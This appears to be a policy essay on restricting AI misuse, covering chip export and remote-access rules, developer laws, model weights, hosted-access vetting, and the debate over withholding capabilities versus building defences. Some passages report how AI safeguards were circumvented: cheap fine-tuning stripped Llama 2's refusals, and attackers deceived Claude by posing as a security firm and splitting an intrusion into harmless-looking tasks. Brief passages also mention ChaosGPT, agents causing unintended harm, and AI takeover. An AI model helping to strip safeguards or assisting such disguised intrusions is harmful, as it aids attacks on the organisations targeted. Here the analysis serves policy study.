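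Smugglers often ship through countries where a buyer needs no licence. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a California businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Since 19 November exporters have needed licences to export to both countries, and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

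Congress may also require proof of where chips are. The Chip Security Act would accept site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, which is the hardest of the three to evade (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). A semiconductor trade group that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply.

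On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can show a chip's location to American auditors. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The package, which had not yet become law, would also block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

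Location tracking resembles Remote ID for drones, because it would identify a misplaced chip without switching it off. Foster plans to propose requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, which is closer to the rule for benchtop DNA synthesizers. The check would make smuggled chips much less useful, provided their new owners couldn't disable it.

Chip controls most resemble the 1995 shutdown of two methamphetamine suppliers in structure, because a few companies supply something that is hard to replace. But a drug maker soon runs out of ingredients and needs more, while a smuggled chip works for years. China also has its own chip industry and far more money than any drug trafficker. The controls are meant to slow a rival state's training of new models, and they do almost nothing to stop someone from running an existing open model on a gaming computer.

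### Data centres and cloud customers

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule.

Meanwhile Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules already prohibited exporting chips to other countries "for" a company based in China, but did not state whether that covered renting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was not an export.

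The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or about twenty other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Data centres that already served such companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

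The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

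If each of those chips sustained 400 trillion operations a second in training, a reasonable rate, 750 of them would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. Regulators use these two figures to identify the most powerful models. The limit therefore prevents a customer from training a leading model in one data centre but leaves plenty of capacity for running open models. A customer could also rent from several data centres, which count together under the rule only if they share work as a single system.

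Sellers have to keep records of how a foreign data centre operator checks who owns its customers. If the operator can't or won't explain, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Installed chips can come under the rule later if the operator takes on a Chinese customer.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. The bureau also now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as contestable.

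These checks resemble those that European chemical sellers make on business customers. Unlike a chemical seller, a cloud company can end the service if it learns something new about the customer. But the American rule concerns who owns the customer and doesn't require anyone to ask what the customer is computing, so it doesn't cover a criminal group that rents eight chips through an ordinary European company. The abandoned 2024 proposal came closer to controlling misuse.

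### Developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

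California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also places duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

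California and New York don't require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Their laws are closest to the 2024 American framework on synthetic DNA, under which suppliers certified their own compliance. The state laws are weaker in that the developer writes much of the standard it promises to meet. But officials do learn about accidents that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, and the laws cost little to follow.

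These duties are fairly easy to enforce against the few developers of leading models, but harder against a foreign developer with no office or revenue in the state. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

### Model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the weights are the part worth protecting because the designs and supporting code of AI models are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

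The framework, a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put model weights under American export control for the first time. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to any country, with exceptions for some trusted companies and destinations. The rule did not cover open weights, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each release of a more powerful open model would therefore have removed some closed models from control.

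Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). It objected mainly to the burden on American companies and the effect on relations with other countries. The November 2026 rule formally deleted the control on weights. The government never enforced that control, so its effect is unknown, as with the 2015 draft on intrusion software. Developers' own security is now the main protection for private weights.

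The export rules on encryption are the obvious precedent for those on model weights, since both dealt with files that cross borders easily. But one programmer could write PGP, while training a leading model takes a large organisation with many chips, so governments have a better chance of controlling weights before publication than they had with encryption software. The US government chose to exempt open weights from its rules, although it has applied export controls to gun files even after publication. If it tried to control published weights too, it would probably face a free-speech challenge like those over encryption code and gun files.

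### What a developer loses by publishing

A developer can't recall a model after publishing it. It can delete its own copy from the internet, but anyone who has downloaded the file can keep using it and pass it on, as happened with the files for the Liberator pistol. The developer also has no user accounts to close and no record of requests to check for attacks. If it later finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch.

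Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safeguards from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing. The altered model refused only about 1 percent of harmful test requests.

A developer can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is like selling diluted fertiliser. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted considerable retraining on such material, though it could still use dangerous information in a user's request. Filtering the data this way may work for specialised biology, but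 it would be hard to do for hacking, since a model good at finding and fixing bugs has learned most of what an attacker needs.

Open models also catch up with closed ones fairly quickly. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed. They may also understate the practical difference, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests.

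The largest open models need expensive servers, which limits who can run them privately. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of about a year earlier. A developer that keeps a capability private can therefore delay its spread, but can't prevent it unless the developers of open models withhold it too.

### Hosted access

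With hosted access, the developer can check each request, refuse it, close the account or tighten the safeguards for everyone at once. Both companies have used this control to offer different capabilities to different customers.

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and some security researchers can ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. Verified users are still not allowed to create malware, steal data or test a system without authorisation. If an unverified user's requests look risky, OpenAI may refuse them or pass them to a weaker model.

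Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic did release Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, but blocked high-risk cyber requests and invited security professionals to apply for an exemption.

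This is customer verification, similar to what DNA suppliers do. The developer can also monitor use after the sale, which a supplier can't do once the DNA has shipped. But judging intent is harder for the developer, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a penetration tester.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers deceived the model by telling it they worked for a security company and splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had been running an open model on its own computers.

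The companies can also end their vetting whenever they like, just as DJI removed its no-fly zones. California's law requires a developer to follow its published safety plan but doesn't require that plan to include customer checks. Competition gives companies a reason to relax these checks. Vetting also requires software to examine many innocent customers' requests to find the few dangerous ones.

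### Harmful uses

Most harmful uses of AI were already crimes. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the email, and section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act can cover AI models just as it covers other programs. Legislators have since filled some gaps in the old law. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and the EU has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring.

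These rules place almost no burden on legitimate users and apply equally to open and closed models. They have the same weaknesses as hacking laws, although police can connect an act to a person more easily when a hosted service has kept records.

The comparison with hacking laws fails when the software acts on its own, because an AI agent can take many steps that nobody specifically asked for. If one of those steps is breaking into a computer, a prosecutor looking for intent may find only that a user gave a careless instruction.

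## Do the precedents favour withholding AI capabilities or preparing for their spread?

People who worry about AI misuse disagree about whether governments should keep dangerous capabilities scarce or prepare for their spread. The precedents mostly favour preparing, since nearly every restriction on a cheap technology was evaded or weakened over time. But they suggest that a restriction can be worth having for a year or two, especially if someone uses the time to build defences. They offer much less guidance on AI systems that cause harm that nobody intended.

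### The case for keeping capabilities scarce

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose letting a dual-use technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would limit who can have it if it helps attackers more and one attack could be catastrophic.

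One proposal would restrict AI that can help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself, so it could spread widely before anyone developed a treatment. Power and water companies often run software that nobody has patched for years, sometimes because the system can't stop for an update or because the developer has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs to find only one.

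Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and states would agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with an expert's skill in virology. Companies that offer hosted access would filter requests and verify customers who need sensitive capabilities.

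The plan is more modest than the comparison with uranium suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it is implausible to keep weights safe from the most capable states, and they would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license them. They write that nonproliferation, their term for limiting the spread, is "not a permanent solution", though it would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

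The 1995 shutdown of two methamphetamine suppliers is the best precedent for this plan. Its effects mostly faded, but it kept some people out of hospital in the meantime.

AI chips differ from drug ingredients because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation is good evidence that larger training runs produce better models, but it doesn't show how much computing power the same skill will require a few years later.

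In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or control technologies and found that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Training a leading AI model still requires a large, visible data centre, but very many people want such models. Running a small published model does not require one.

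### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but she thinks long-term restrictions are the wrong answer. She points out that a government can aim a policy at the most advanced models or at a fixed capability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can make them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it.

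She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for this fall in cost. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. If the cost kept falling at that rate, it would be $46,000 by 2024 and $4,600 by 2026. One company's claim is too little evidence for a forecast, but at that rate a rule meant for a few large developers could soon cover small firms and then individuals. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys became outdated in a similar way as computers got cheaper.

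Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in an advanced model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

She supports some delay because it lengthens the buffer, and she approves of developers keeping their most advanced models private for a while. Her practical disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is smaller than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely, but in the April 2025 version of their paper they describe restriction as a way to gain time. They still disagree about whether restricting access or building defences should get most of the effort.

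Bernardi and colleagues say those defences could make a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, reduce the chance that it succeeds, or limit the damage if it does. For a cyberattack on a power grid, they suggest better detection of intruders and international agreements on prosecution to discourage attempts, AI-assisted defence to block them, and spare capacity and plans for rapid repair to limit the damage. They offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have shown that they work.

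### The argument over who gains from AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. They reject nonproliferation and want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to deal with harm. They argue that safeguards inside a model can't stop most misuse, because the model lacks the context to judge a request. A persuasive email, for example, may be meant for advertising or for stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

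They also think restricting AI creates new dangers. If only a few companies can offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a flaw in it could affect all of them. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

The main factual dispute is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have found far more flaws than humans could, but defenders have used them to make software safer. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that finding a flaw doesn't help a water company that can't install the fix.

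Each side is probably right about some systems. A popular browser updates itself within days, so better tools for finding flaws should make it safer. The FREAK attack supports the more pessimistic view for neglected systems, since many websites still accepted weak ciphers long after the export rules had ended.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted part of this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They wrote that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk, and that giving selected defenders early access to models was useful but not enough. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

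They argued that restrictions could delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because open models follow the best closed ones so closely. A government that wanted more time would have to control open models, then perhaps every release, and would face the same demand with each new technology. They cited a 1995 Senate bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

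Narayanan and Kapoor also admit a serious weakness in their position. Resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to act, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Preparing is the better policy only if governments do it, and the precedents suggest they may not. Congress let the security programme for chemical plants lapse in 2023, and local police waited years for a quick way to find out who owned a drone.

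Other critics deny that AI will spread like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The blogger oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If AI does advance quickly, defenders will have less time and the precedents will be a poorer guide. Toner concedes that her strategy might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years.

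### What defenders could do in six months

Suppose a developer discovers in January that its unreleased model can break into water plants' control systems, and that an open model can do the same by July. Six months is within the range of recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose also that the developer's model can help a novice make a known virus. Toner doesn't say how long her proposed defences would take, but experience with similar measures allows a rough guess.

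| Defence | Ready by July? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model to selected defenders | Yes | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations when it announced the model |
| Write patches for the flaws it finds | Mostly | Software makers can act quickly, if they are still in business |
| Install the patches in every water plant | No | Some plants can't stop for updates |
| Train staff and rehearse a shutdown | Partly | Large utilities could do it, but many small ones would need help |
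| Replace old control systems | No | Buying and installing the equipment takes years |
| Update DNA screening software | Yes | Developers fixed their tools for AI-redesigned proteins before the study of that weakness appeared |
| Require every DNA supplier to screen | No | The narrower American policy took 18 months to write and allows 340 days for compliance |
| Stockpile masks | Partly | Governments can buy existing stock, but factories need time to make more |
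| Develop and approve a new vaccine | No | The first covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome |

A six-month buffer is long enough to change software and share information, but too short to pass most laws, complete most construction or develop most medicines. The usable time may be even shorter. A water authority that spends three months finding money and staff has three months left to do the work.

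Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their spread. If tests had given a clear warning in the previous September, defenders would have gained four months. If open-model developers then waited another six months before publishing, the buffer would total 16 months. That might be enough for a vaccine and many more patches, but not for replacing old equipment across the country.

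Some attackers won't wait for the open model. They may steal a closed model's weights or trick a hosted model into helping them, as the group that used Claude in 2025 did. Defenders will therefore face fewer capable attackers during the buffer, but still some.

Governments have rarely used such periods well. Police in most American states and cities got the power to stop threatening drones only in December 2025, ten years after the first drone register. Companies sold gun kits for years before the federal rule of 2022. The best counterexample is the policy on benchtop DNA synthesizers. Officials issued it when there were still few machines to replace, almost two years before the date when forecasters expected a machine that could make DNA 5,000 letters long.

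That policy also combines the two approaches. It restricts what a machine will make, to prepare for a time when many more laboratories own one.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Encryption software and gun files are also cheap to copy, and governments failed to recall either. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model after publication. But a large model still needs expensive chips to run. Defences can also be cheap to copy. A software company can send a patch to a million computers for little more than it costs to send it to one, although the owners still have to install it.

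One AI model can write advertisements, teach virology and look for flaws in a bank's software. General-purpose 3D printers are the closest precedent, and the laws on them show how hard it is to block one use without disturbing the others. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist but also students and scientists working on disease. A model with many uses can also create several threats at once. Water plants, hospitals and DNA suppliers might all need to prepare in the same six months, whereas governments in the earlier cases often took years to deal with one threat.

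AI can also strengthen defence. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes systems that learn what normal activity looks like, then flag and contain anything unusual. Restricting AI may therefore take a useful tool away from the likely victims of attacks, a drawback that restrictions on hacking tools shared. Restrictions on ghost guns don't have this drawback, because a ghost gun does nothing to protect its likely victims.

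Sandberg favours speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. For AI, the obvious method is to give defenders a new capability first, which means withholding it from everyone else for a time. This should work better for software than for biology. A model might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

AI agents also weaken deterrence, which most of the earlier laws relied on. Those laws could threaten a kit seller with financial loss or a hacker with prison, but neither threat gives an agent a reason to comply.

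A regulator can still punish the company that runs an agent, so this difference strengthens the case for duties on developers. Such duties help less if someone runs an agent anonymously, or deliberately releases one without safeguards, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. ChaosGPT, an early agent they mention, was instructed to cause harm and was too weak to do so, but a more capable agent might succeed.

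Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from an AI acting against its users' intentions as a speculative risk. They expect an unreliable system to fail at less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. That argument would fail for an agent that did serious harm during testing, before anyone trusted it. Their claim that defences against misuse would also help against such an AI is more convincing, since a well-protected network is harder for both people and agents to enter.

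Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. She notes that people have long experience of adapting as criminals get more powerful tools, but no experience with machines more capable than people. The precedents can't settle the debate about takeover, because none of the earlier technologies could pursue a goal of its own.

### Would anyone have to monitor everybody?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't remove such common materials, and they couldn't rely on punishment because a few people would destroy a city even if it meant their own death. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

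He concludes that such a world would need surveillance good enough to catch nearly anyone who began preparing an attack. In his example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Governments might have to build the system in advance, since a dangerous discovery could give them only days or hours of warning.

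Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He leaves open whether a weapon that easy to make is possible, and he warns that even a system kept on standby could help a future tyrant. He also suggests narrower measures, including having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't buy their own synthesis machines.

Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats invention too much like drawing balls at random from an urn. Researchers could map which technologies are likely to follow from existing ones and identify the dangerous ones early. The forecasts for DNA synthesizers show that this is possible for a machine that improves gradually. It may be harder for AI, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

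Ćirković also argues that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed. Oppressive governments radicalise some of their victims, so universal surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to catch. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect, and his main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

None of the other proposals requires Bostrom's system. Hendrycks and his co-authors would put most checks on chip sellers, data centres and developers. But a check at one supplier can still affect many people, because a company that filters requests to a hosted model has to examine every customer's requests. Preparing for the spread of AI also involves monitoring, such as scanning email for fraud and screening DNA orders.

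Checks at suppliers stop working once a dangerous model is public and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. A government that still tried to withhold it would have to inspect private computers, and even then would miss some. Toner's uranium example describes this situation, which is the best reason to treat restriction as temporary.

A government's next options depend on the threat. If the threat is a virus, officials can still check the suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment. Hacking requires only a computer and a target, so the realistic alternative to monitoring everyone is to protect the targets and accept that some attacks will succeed.

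That may be tolerable for most cyberattacks but not for an attack that could kill millions, because stopping even 99 percent of attackers can still leave a large risk. Bostrom's argument would become hard to avoid if AI made such an attack possible with household materials. The measures he describes would require almost every country to take part, because people could prepare an attack in any country that refused. Supplier checks need far fewer countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China and the United States both have reason to keep advanced chips from terrorists, just as Washington helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese specialists discuss whether their governments could cooperate against such misuse.
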